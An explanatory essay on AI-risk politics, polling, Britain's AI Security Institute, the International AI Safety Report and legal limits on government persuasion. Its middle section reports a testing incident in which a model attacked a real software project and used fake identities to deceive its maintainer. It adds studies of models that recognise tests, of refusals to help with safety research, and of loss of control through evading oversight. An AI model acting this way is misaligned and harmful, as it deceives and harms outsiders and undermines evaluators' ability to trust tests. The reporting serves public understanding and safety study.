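Someone who calls the danger a hoax is claiming both that AI will not escape human control and that the people warning about it are being dishonest. Evidence about their motives bears only on their honesty. If Anthropic stands to gain from regulation, a careful listener should give its warnings less weight, but that gain is not evidence about whether anyone can control its models. She should also discount statements from Huang, who sells the chips, and from the administration, which faced elections in November and had tied its reputation to the AI boom.

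The charge of dishonesty is also hard to sustain against everyone who has warned about AI. The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows that concern extends well beyond a few executives. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Coxon's post attacked Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so he is unlikely to have been speaking for Anthropic, though an advocacy group could still have helped him.

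Sacks has better support for his claim that advocacy groups are well funded. He cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it, and who traces much of their money to a few donors. But their spending doesn't show that they caused the public's worry. Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction was the least persuasive theme campaigners could use. Americans also had a real, recent attack by AI agents to worry about.

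### Republican critics

Some of Trump's supporters wanted more control over AI. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, planned to appear with Coxon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders at an event calling for greater controls. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Effective altruists had a part in the origins of Humans First, the group behind the letter, so some of Trump's allies suspect it is a front for wealthy donors. That suspicion may be fair, but Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley were already warning about AI in 2025 (Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025)).

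Elected Republicans were more cautious. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, expressed mild concern and urged companies to regulate themselves, then backed Trump. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, broke with the president over data centres, saying the companies building them had dug their own grave.

Altman responded to the China argument by saying that no amount of competitive pressure could justify recklessness. In the Talking Points Memo article, John Light compares the administration's position with that of oil and coal companies, which used to claim that other countries would burn fossil fuels if America didn't. The comparison shows that this argument is convenient for people with something to sell, but it could still be partly true in both cases.

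Democrats called on Congress to act, but they had no agreed plan either. Effective altruism also has critics outside Trump's party, including a Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company who told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

### What the government did about the same models

Three months before Trump's posts, his administration had treated some AI models as dangerous. In June he signed an executive order telling national-security agencies to develop tests of advanced models' hacking abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by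 the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, describes the order and what followed.

But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls (rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Sacks continued to argue against requiring companies to get approval.

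These actions don't necessarily contradict what Trump said in September. Someone can believe that criminals or foreign governments will use a powerful model to break into computers, and also believe that no model will ever act against its makers. Tests of hacking ability address this kind of misuse but not alignment risk.

But Trump did not keep to that distinction. He called "all other things bad" about AI a hoax, along with a takeover, and that would include the hacking his own order addressed. In the same series of posts, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit neatly on either side of the distinction, because models that had escaped from a test did the hacking. Tests meant only to prepare a government for human hackers might also help it prepare for runaway models, because they show how much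 damage an escaped model could do.

The export controls may also have been motivated less by risk than by a quarrel between the administration and Anthropic. ABC News mentions that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and Curi and Caputo describe major disputes between the company and the administration during 2026. OpenAI's limited release suggests that the government was not acting purely out of hostility to Anthropic, but outsiders have little other evidence. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, November 2026).

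Some secrecy is reasonable. Attackers could learn from detailed results which model to use and for what, and developers could train their models to pass tests whose questions they had seen. But the government could publish how many models it had examined, what made a model "covered", and how often it had asked for a delay without creating either risk. Unlike Britons, who can read the Food Standards Agency's advice to ministers, Americans who heard Trump call AI risk a hoax had no good way to find out what his agencies had concluded.

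The administration took further steps after the September posts. Parks (2026), in *Trump administration misspells United States in AI memorandum*, reports that by 30 September it was promoting a signed memorandum on an AI accord. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary as members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Four days later Gold (2026), in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, was moving forward with an investigation of AI safety, though nobody knew how extensive it would be.

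### What Americans thought

Polls about AI cover different topics, but news reports often present the answers as a single public mood. In the table, the Annenberg poll comes from Roytburg and the Politico poll from Forlini. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) gives the results of the New York Times and Siena College poll of 1,503 likely voters. The wording comes from the news reports, not the questionnaires.

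| Poll, and when it appeared | View | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, by 14 September | Opposed a new data centre in their own community | 61% | 54% | – |
| New York Times/Siena, 15 September | Opposed building data centres to power AI | 61% | 47% | 75% |
| Politico, by 23 September | Thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% | – | – |

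Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of fear of AI. People may object to a data centre's heavy electricity use but think its software is harmless, and people who expect AI to escape human control may still welcome the local tax revenue.

Axios wrote in December 2025 that poll after poll had found deep concern about AI, particularly among people nervous about getting or keeping a job. That summary doesn't give the number of people who expected AI to take their jobs, or separate Republicans from Democrats.

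Of the three figures, only Politico's is about catastrophic risk. "At least a moderate risk" could mean a 5 percent chance to one person and 40 percent to another, so the result can't show whether the public's view is well calibrated. The Politico figure is higher than the 44 percent of American adults who thought AI could threaten the human race in the earlier polls that Corvino and Li cite. But the questions differ, and the earlier polls were taken about three years before, with rapid progress in AI in between.

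Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the campaign began. If so, the campaign may have failed or even backfired, but her figure doesn't establish either, because a single poll can't show growth and the public was also hearing from Coxon, Amodei and Altman in those weeks. The two data centre polls also can't show the campaign's effect. The Annenberg results were out by the afternoon of Trump's posts, and the Times published its own the next day, so few if any of the interviews can have taken place after the posts. Republican opposition was seven points lower in the later poll, but one poll asked about people's own communities and the other about data centres in general.

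Even well-designed polls could easily miss an effect of the campaign. Battiston and colleagues found that an optimistic political statement lowered support for political intervention by about three points. If two polls each reached 500 Republicans, a change of less than about six points between them could be due to chance. So no measured change in opinion can be credited to the campaign, though it may have had a modest effect in either direction.

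### Whether belief in AI risk is becoming partisan

Trump has given his supporters a partisan reason to dismiss the warnings. He accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI and grouped the panic with the Russia investigation and his impeachments, which many Republicans already regard as unfair attacks on him. Republicans who accept that comparison can reject the warnings without considering whether developers can control their models. Forlini reports that some people fear the attacks on the warnings will destroy the emerging common ground on AI rules.

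Republicans and Democrats already differ on data centres, by 28 points in the Times poll. The September posts probably did not contribute to this gap, given when the poll appeared. None of these polls shows whether the two parties also differ about catastrophic risk. Politicians and activists did not split neatly along party lines over AI safety in September, since Bannon and Sanders were on the same side.

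Trump's influence over Republican voters also has limits. He had been praising data centres as a "Golden Goose" and saying communities that rejected them would end up "backwards and poor", but 54 percent of Republicans in the Annenberg poll did not want one nearby.

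## Official reports on AI risk: Britain's safety institute and the International AI Safety Report

Three years before President Trump called an AI takeover a hoax, the British government listed loss of control among the possible dangers of AI. In October 2023, a week before hosting the first international summit on AI safety, it published *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the most capable general-purpose models. According to the paper, people might lose control by increasingly handing over important decisions to AI systems, or the systems might act to gain influence themselves. The paper described the likelihood of this as controversial, since many experts thought it very low and many others were worried.

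In a speech accompanying the paper, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it. Southwood's 1989 report had similarly described the danger of BSE as very unlikely but extremely serious, and ministers then tended to repeat only the reassuring half. Sunak included both halves but gave no probability, so listeners could interpret "most unlikely" in very different ways.

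At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests powerful models and publishes research on them.

### From safety to security

The institute's original work ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says that the new name reflects a focus on dangers such as biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and that the institute will not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) gave the same reason in a letter to the chair of the Commons science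 committee.

AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the change as a shift towards defence and national security, because the renamed body would work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with its dropping bias as a research topic. His claim was more accurate for loss of control. AISI's list of publications covers a March 2025 plan for research on loss of control, tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, and an alignment research fund that had reached £27 million by February 2026.

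More awkwardly, the government also promised in the press release that the institute would help "boost public confidence in AI" and speed up its adoption. It announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day on using AI in public services. The government was therefore promoting AI, working with a developer and testing that developer's models, much as the old agriculture ministry had looked after both farmers and food safety. Publishing findings that embarrass its partners, as AISI did in 2026, is one way for it to reduce the doubt this creates.

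### How the international report records disagreement

The countries at the 2023 summit also commissioned a regular review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The more than 100 experts who contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content. AISI coordinated the interim version of May 2024. The report aims to summarise evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes.

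When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes their different views without taking a vote or an average. The first full edition, published in January 2025, found a broad consensus that the AI of the time was not capable enough for people to lose control of it. It also reported that experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and some thought it was fairly unlikely but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

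The February 2026 edition gives a similar account of future risks but slightly more cause for concern about current systems. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary, explains that people might lose control of AI systems if those systems could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Current systems may show early signs of these abilities, and experts' views on how likely a loss of control is "vary widely". The 2026 edition still judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. It also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which mattered a great deal for AISI's own work later that year.

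Neither edition of the International AI Safety Report gives a probability of losing control of AI, so someone who reads that expert views vary widely can't tell whether most experts think the danger is remote or whether they are evenly split. Bengio and colleagues could have quoted the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The case against this is that the figure depends on who answered and how the question was worded, and newspapers would quote it without mentioning either.

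### An attack during a test

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well AI models could hack by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. During this task, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week after staff discovered the attack, counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

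AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. The programmer Simon Willison thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no filters. His explanation fits the hacking better than the fake accounts. AISI had assumed that a model with alignment training would leave strangers alone without being told to, and Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when it had everything it needed to finish the task as intended.

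In August AISI wrote that it had not identified any resulting real-world harm, though some actions had had limited effects in contained circumstances. In October AISI (2026) went further, writing that "no real-world harm was caused". Ministers had similarly gone from saying "no evidence" to saying "safe" over BSE, but the gap between the two claims is much smaller here. The attack left records, and AISI reviewed every run, worked with the website that hosted the code and contacted the people affected, so it would probably have found any serious damage.

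Anthropic's public position also changed. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company emphasized the test, saying the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about safe testing. By late October it was calling its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. The researchers recreated the moment just before the attack in a simulation with no internet access, and added facts to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, although when asked separately it often said that an attack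 would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

They then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did so in at most 1 percent of runs.

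Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the fall at Anthropic means its newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. The newer models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret. In 89 percent of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fake, so it might act differently on the real internet.

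AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. They have also given the material to METR, an outside evaluation group, for its own review.

### One finding in three versions

A press officer who wanted to calm people could describe all this accurately as follows.

> In a controlled test with its safeguards switched off, an AI model went beyond its instructions. A human reviewer stopped it and nobody was harmed. In later tests, the company's newer models almost never behaved this way.

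A campaigner who wanted to frighten them could be just as accurate.

> An AI model attacked a stranger's software project and invented people to achieve its goal. When researchers replayed the attack, the model continued even after they made clear that the victim was real. Most of the leading models they tested have tried something similar.

The press officer leaves out that the reviewer was a member of the public whom the model had been trying to deceive. The press officer also omits that the newer models often suspected they were being tested, and that another company's models were getting worse. The phrase "went beyond its instructions" is vague enough to cover a minor fault, such as a program using too much electricity.

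The campaigner's version omits the open internet access, the missing filters and the fact that the attack failed. It also leaves out that the later attacks took place in simulations, and that an explicit instruction stopped the model in 22 of 25 runs. People who read it would probably overestimate how likely the chatbot on their phone is to do the same.

Real headlines tended to be alarming. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) suggests cruelty, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably biased towards finishing its task. Arghire's headline, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), could leave readers thinking that harm had occurred.

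A calibrated version is possible, but it is about twice as long as either of the others.

During a hacking exercise, an AI model attacked a real, unrelated software project and used fake identities to deceive its maintainer. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safety filters. The attack failed, and the testers found no resulting harm. In simulations, the same model often attacked again, and several other models sometimes did. Newer models from the same company rarely did, but they may have realised they were being tested. Nobody knows how often this would happen in ordinary use.

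Nobody has tested these three versions, but researchers could compare them as Brodeur and colleagues compared texts on AI and energy. They could then ask readers whether anyone was harmed and whether newer models are known to be safer, which are both questions with right answers.

### What to believe when experts disagree

A person's beliefs about the July attack are accurate if they match what happened. It is less clear what would make a belief about future loss of control accurate, because the outcome isn't known yet and experts disagree.

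Survey answers can be summarized by their median or their mean, and the two can differ widely. The AI researchers' median estimate in 2023 was 5 percent, but their mean was 16.2 percent. Suppose nine of ten experts put a risk at 1 percent and the other puts it at 51 percent. The median is 1 percent and the mean is 6 percent. A listener who can't tell which expert is right, and gives each an equal chance, should use the mean, because there is a one in ten chance that she faces a 51 percent risk. The median, however, is less affected by a few careless or attention-seeking answers. Anyone whose estimate is between about 5 and 16 percent reasonably agrees with the researchers surveyed, while an estimate of zero or 100 percent needs a special reason.

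Experts also disagree about the pace of AI progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its predicted dates much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute had published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026 (superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting contests).

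| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | The update's authors | A panel polled in April and May 2026 |
| Milestone | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Forecast | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), assuming it happens this century |

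The definitions explain only part of the gap. Beating the top experts is harder than beating good professionals, which should make the AI Futures Project's date the later of the two. But the panel's milestone covers "every" occupation, so one profession where AI lags could delay it for years. Timing may also matter, because the panel answered before the summer of 2026, and the AI Futures Project bases its new forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

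Averaging the two groups' probabilities makes more sense than averaging their dates, which gives a year in the late 2030s that neither group favours. If the AI Futures Project's figure is taken as 50 percent and the panel would have said 2 percent, someone who thinks each group is equally likely to be right would put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 26 percent. (The 2 percent is invented, and the calculation treats the two milestones as the same.) That makes such AI unlikely by then, but much more than a remote possibility. This estimate is about capability, and very capable AI might stay under human control, so a person could accept the earliest date and still consistently think the risk of losing control is low.

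Anthropic's survey *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found a similar split between insiders and the public. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The public's lower expectations therefore seem to come less from ignorance of current AI than from expecting slower progress. Whether the public is wrong about this depends on how good the insiders' forecasts are. Insiders see unreleased models, which is an advantage, but they also chose to work at the company and have a stake in its success.

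### Testing the public's calibration

Nobody can yet tell whether estimates of the risk of losing control of AI are right or wrong, so a survey would have to test something related, such as whether people know the range of expert opinion. A pollster could ask people to guess the median estimate AI researchers gave in 2023, and how many researchers gave a much higher one. People could answer accurately even if they thought all the experts were mistaken. The questions would identify those who believe that no serious researcher is worried, or that all of them are.

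A survey could also ask people to sort claims into past events and predictions. For example, an AI model has used fake identities to deceive a real person, but no AI system has permanently escaped human control. The Anthropic survey suggests that Americans might do fairly well at this task.

It is harder to test whether people change their minds in response to evidence, but more revealing. Someone might think at first that a newer model is equally likely to be truly safer than Mythos 5 or just as dangerous. Suppose a safe model behaves well in 95 percent of simulated runs and a dangerous one in 40 percent. After one good run, she should raise her estimate that the model is safe from 50 to 70 percent. If she then learns that the model can often recognise a test, so that even a dangerous one would behave well in 90 percent of runs, her estimate should fall to 51 percent. Researchers could give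 people these two facts in turn and see who revises upwards and then most of the way back down. People who ignore the good result are failing to respond to evidence, and so are people who stay just as reassured after learning that the model can recognise tests.

A simpler version needs no figures. Before a new model's test results come out, researchers could ask people how a bad result would affect their worry, and how a good one would. Anyone who treats the test as evidence and would worry more after a failure must worry at least slightly less after a success. It would also be useful to ask a minister the same questions.

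### Opinion in Britain

The British government's Public Attitudes to Data and AI tracker, a survey run since 2021, could in principle show whether official warnings changed what people believe. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published the second wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022), a year before the summit, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the fourth, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a year after it.

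OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks after the second wave of CDEI's survey came out. The third wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, described an "explosion" of generative AI into public view and found that more people than before said they could at least partly explain what AI was. Months of using chatbots and reading about them are a likelier reason for this than a government discussion paper, and people who feel able to explain AI may still have an inaccurate view of its dangers. A survey that asks new people the same questions each year can't separate the effect of a summit from the effect of a product that millions of people had tried.

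The fourth wave also came out in December 2024, before either full edition of the International AI Safety Report and before the institute changed its name, so it can't measure their effect. In a newer official survey, conducted between November 2025 and March 2026, DSIT found that 74 percent of respondents were concerned that AI might give inaccurate information. Most of the interviews took place before the 2026 edition, and all took place before the July attack. Concern about inaccurate information is also very different from concern about losing control of AI.

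Researchers would need a randomised experiment to show whether the reports change beliefs, and AISI would be well placed to pay for one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its overview for general readers, aims to promote "a shared understanding" of what AI can do, but download counts won't show whether anyone has understood it.

### Too speculative or too mild

Some critics object that an official report on loss of control makes speculation seem more credible than it should. The experiments partly support them. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, and official publication may add to that effect, even with many caveats. But a government that waited for proof would repeat the mistake made over BSE, which is why the Phillips Inquiry advised officials to be open about uncertainty. Some risks that were once speculative have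 also since been observed. AISI wrote in August 2026 that deception by a model in pursuit of a goal had until recently been "largely theoretical". A rule against speculation would have kept such deception out of the 2023 discussion paper, three years before a model tried to deceive a real person. This doesn't make every other scenario in such reports likely, and permanent loss of control is still a forecast.

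The opposite objection is that the authors soften their warnings to keep governments' support. Governments approve the summaries of the United Nations' climate reports line by line, but Bengio and his colleagues decide the final text of theirs. Governments could still influence the drafting without giving an order. An author who hopes that 29 governments will keep supporting the project has a reason to avoid sentences that one of them would hate, and to write instead that "views vary widely", which none of them could object to. The climate panel publishes its drafts and reviewers' comments. If Bengio and his colleagues did the same, outsiders could see which sentences had become milder and who had asked for the changes.

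AISI's recent record is better evidence against softening. It disclosed an attack that its own test had made possible, admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough, and published damaging findings about the models of a company its government works with. It also publishes reassuring results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, though two of them often refused to help with it. Unlike the promotional agency in the earlier worked example, AISI gives warnings often enough for its good news to be informative. Its incident report also calls AISI "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", but that judgement would be more convincing from an outside evaluator such as METR.

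## Legal limits on government persuasion, and the public's part in AI policy

Britain's government tests AI models, promotes AI and asks voters to approve its AI policy. Many other democratic governments also try to influence the opinions they will later cite as support. The problem can be put as an argument:

1. AI policy in a democracy gets part of its authority from voters' approval.
2. Few voters can check claims about AI's risks for themselves, so they rely on what others tell them, including the government.
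3. The government chooses what to tell them partly to win support for policies it has already picked.
4. Public support for those policies is therefore partly the government's own product, and it is weaker evidence of consent than if people had reached their views independently.

A shift of two or three points in public opinion, like the one an optimistic statement produced in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, matters most when the public is closely divided. It could turn 49 percent support into a majority, but it couldn't produce a majority for a policy that two-thirds of people oppose.

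*Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), by the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, offers good evidence that American politicians often choose a policy before they choose how to describe it. Jacobs and Shapiro used interviews with officials and White House documents to study President Bill Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994. They found that Clinton's team used polls mainly to find language that would sell the plan, not to decide what should be in it. They call this "crafted talk". It can make a government look responsive because it uses the public's own vocabulary.

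Clinton's health plan also shows that crafted talk can fail. Support was high when he announced it but fell as opponents campaigned against it, and Congress dropped it within about a year. George Edwards found in *On Deaf Ears* (2003) that presidents seldom move public opinion towards their policies. Opinions of AI may be easier to change, because many Americans have no settled view of it, whereas most had experience of doctors and insurers. Brodeur and colleagues changed some opinions of AI considerably with one short text. Persuasion is also easier when opponents cannot respond, which is more of a danger in China, where the law puts science popularization under the Communist Party's leadership.

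Governments can reply that they have a duty to inform people and to argue for their policies. Voters can't judge a policy unless someone explains the reasons for it, and if ministers kept quiet, people would hear mainly from AI companies and campaign groups, which also select their facts. That is a good reason for governments to argue openly, but it doesn't justify hiding who wrote a message or withholding results that might change people's minds. A reasonable test is whether people would still support the policy if they knew who was speaking and what had been left out.

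### The American ban on covert propaganda

American law on government persuasion mainly protects people's ability to know who is speaking. Congress's spending laws regularly ban the use of public money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" that Congress has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interprets the ban case by case. It counts a message as covert propaganda if the agency behind it conceals its role from the intended audience.

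Its best-known decision on social media concerned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in 2014 proposed a rule defining which streams and wetlands federal law protects. During the public comment period, the EPA created a page on Thunderclap, a service that posted one message from many people's accounts at the same time. The message began, "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it". It went out from 980 accounts and may have reached 1.8 million people.

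GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) classed the message as covert propaganda because only those who signed up knew that the EPA had written it. Their friends and followers did not. GAO had earlier reached the same conclusion about ready-made news videos that a federal health agency supplied to television stations, which knew the source, for broadcast to viewers who did not.

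The case fits the argument about consent closely, because the EPA was asking the public for its views while arranging for hundreds of people to express support in the agency's words. In its reply to GAO, EPA (2016) pointed out that these people had chosen to send the message and could edit the text, so they were not mere conduits. This describes the supporters fairly, but it doesn't help a reader who sees a friend's opinion and doesn't know that a government agency drafted it.

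GAO allowed another EPA campaign that also offered people prewritten tweets, because the tweets ended with the agency's Twitter name. GAO found a separate breach in an EPA blog post, which linked to pages where two campaign groups urged readers to contact Congress. The spending laws also forbid agencies from using public money for such indirect lobbying on pending legislation.

Enforcement is weak. GAO told the EPA to calculate and report the cost of the unlawful activity, but the agency hadn't tracked staff time by project. GAO's opinions also don't bind the executive branch. In 2005 the Justice Department told agencies that the ban did not cover purely informational unsigned material, but GAO disputed this interpretation.

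The courts give the government even more freedom, because the First Amendment restricts what it does to other people's speech, not what it says itself. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could make cattle producers pay for beef advertisements they disagreed with, because the advertisements were the government's own speech. The advertisements credited "America's Beef Producers", and three dissenting judges objected that the government should have to identify itself. However, the court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their views.

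### Impartial communication in Britain

In Britain, the main limits are rules for civil servants. The Civil Service Code requires honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Under official guidance, government publicity should be relevant to the government's responsibilities, objective and explanatory, not party political, and good value for money.

"Impartial" here means impartial between political parties, not between views of AI. Civil servants may explain and defend the policy of the ministers in office, so a campaign to raise public confidence in AI is acceptable as long as it doesn't promote the governing party. The objectivity requirement could rule out a one-sided campaign, but the government's own staff are mostly responsible for applying it.

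The Advertising Standards Authority, which is funded by the advertising industry rather than the government, regulates paid government advertisements. In 2010 it ruled against two government press advertisements on climate change because they stated predictions of extreme weather too confidently. It could object on the same grounds to an advertisement that called AI safe without qualification, but it does not regulate ministers' speeches.

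The table applies both countries' rules to kinds of AI message that governments have used or could use. Some entries are judgement calls, since neither GAO nor a British regulator has ruled on these examples.

| Message about AI | American rules | British rules |
|---|---|---|
| An agency's article, printed as a newspaper's own | Catch it | Catch it, through official guidance |
| An agency's signed post attacking safety campaigners | Probably miss it | Probably catch it as polemical |
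| A leader's own speech or post calling the risk a hoax | Miss it | Miss it |
| A signed exhibition showing only the benefits | Miss it | Catch it only if officials enforce objectivity |
| A signed, paid advertisement calling AI safe | Miss it | The advertising regulator can act |
| Safety-test results that the government keeps secret | Miss them | Miss them |

Both sets of rules deal better with hidden sources than with omitted facts. The exhibitions in Japan and the assurances about British beef mostly identified their source, but they misled people by leaving out facts. The American ban covers only propaganda within the United States, so it would not have stopped even the CIA's 1955 plan for disguised publicity in Japan.

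### Canada's 30-day consultation

Canada's recent experience shows that people can suspect manufactured consent even when the government openly puts its name on all its communications. Throughout October 2025, the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public to help shape a new AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that over 11,300 participants gave more than 64,600 answers to 26 open questions. A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports.

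OpenMedia, an internet campaign group, complains in *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the survey asked "almost nothing" about harms and risks. That is only a slight exaggeration. Two of the 26 questions mention risks from AI, and another mentions its limitations and biases. None mentions job losses or damage to the environment, and none asks whether Canada should adopt AI faster. One asks how Canada can build public trust in AI, which assumes people trust it too little.

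More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter protesting the "National Sprint" on AI strategy, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*. The letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, calls the sprint a "facade for manufacturing consent". The signatories wanted a deadline in February 2026, a more representative task force and a rewritten survey. They refused to take part and instead held a People's Consultation on AI until 23 March 2026, then sent its submissions to the government.

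The letter is evidence of distrust, but it doesn't prove that ministers had already made up their minds. The boycott probably also made the official responses friendlier to AI. In Britain's *GM Nation?* debate, by contrast, opponents submitted most of the forms.

The people who did respond weren't typical of the country either. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* gives technology's share of the sectors represented as 35 percent. The full summary shows that this percentage is based on the 1,860 people who named a sector, about one in six of all participants.

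### What the language models made of the answers

ISED used four large language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the responses into themes. Staff checked the work at several stages, and ISED says the system put at least 90 percent of responses into the right category. ISED took some of its summary's wording directly from the models.

An error rate of up to 10 percent matters little for a popular theme but could badly distort a rare one. Suppose 2 percent of the 64,600 answers, or 1,292, express a certain minority view, and the system correctly files 90 percent of them. If it also wrongly files 1 percent of all the other answers under that view, the category will hold 1,163 correct answers and 633 wrong ones. More than a third of the category would then be mistakes. (The 2 and 1 percent are invented.)

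Attard-Frost, in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, points out that ISED did not explain its prompts, its sorting criteria or how its staff checked the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell which kinds of answers the models tended to misclassify.

The summary also has no figures for how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, an analysis by a technology news site, counted keywords instead. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 percent of entries and words about harms in 34.6 percent. Environmental harms came up in 27 percent, even though no question asked about them, so the survey's framing did not stop people from raising their own concerns. But keyword counts are a rough guide to opinion. For example, BetaKit counted "privacy" as a sign of concern about harm, but someone could use the word while praising Canada's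 privacy laws.

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Geist (2026) compared the task force's reports with the government's summary of them. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian companies. Geist found that the government's summary largely left out this disagreement and presented trust as a goal everyone agreed on. He used two chatbots to summarise the reports, so his comparison has some of the same weaknesses as ISED's analysis, but anyone can check it against the originals.

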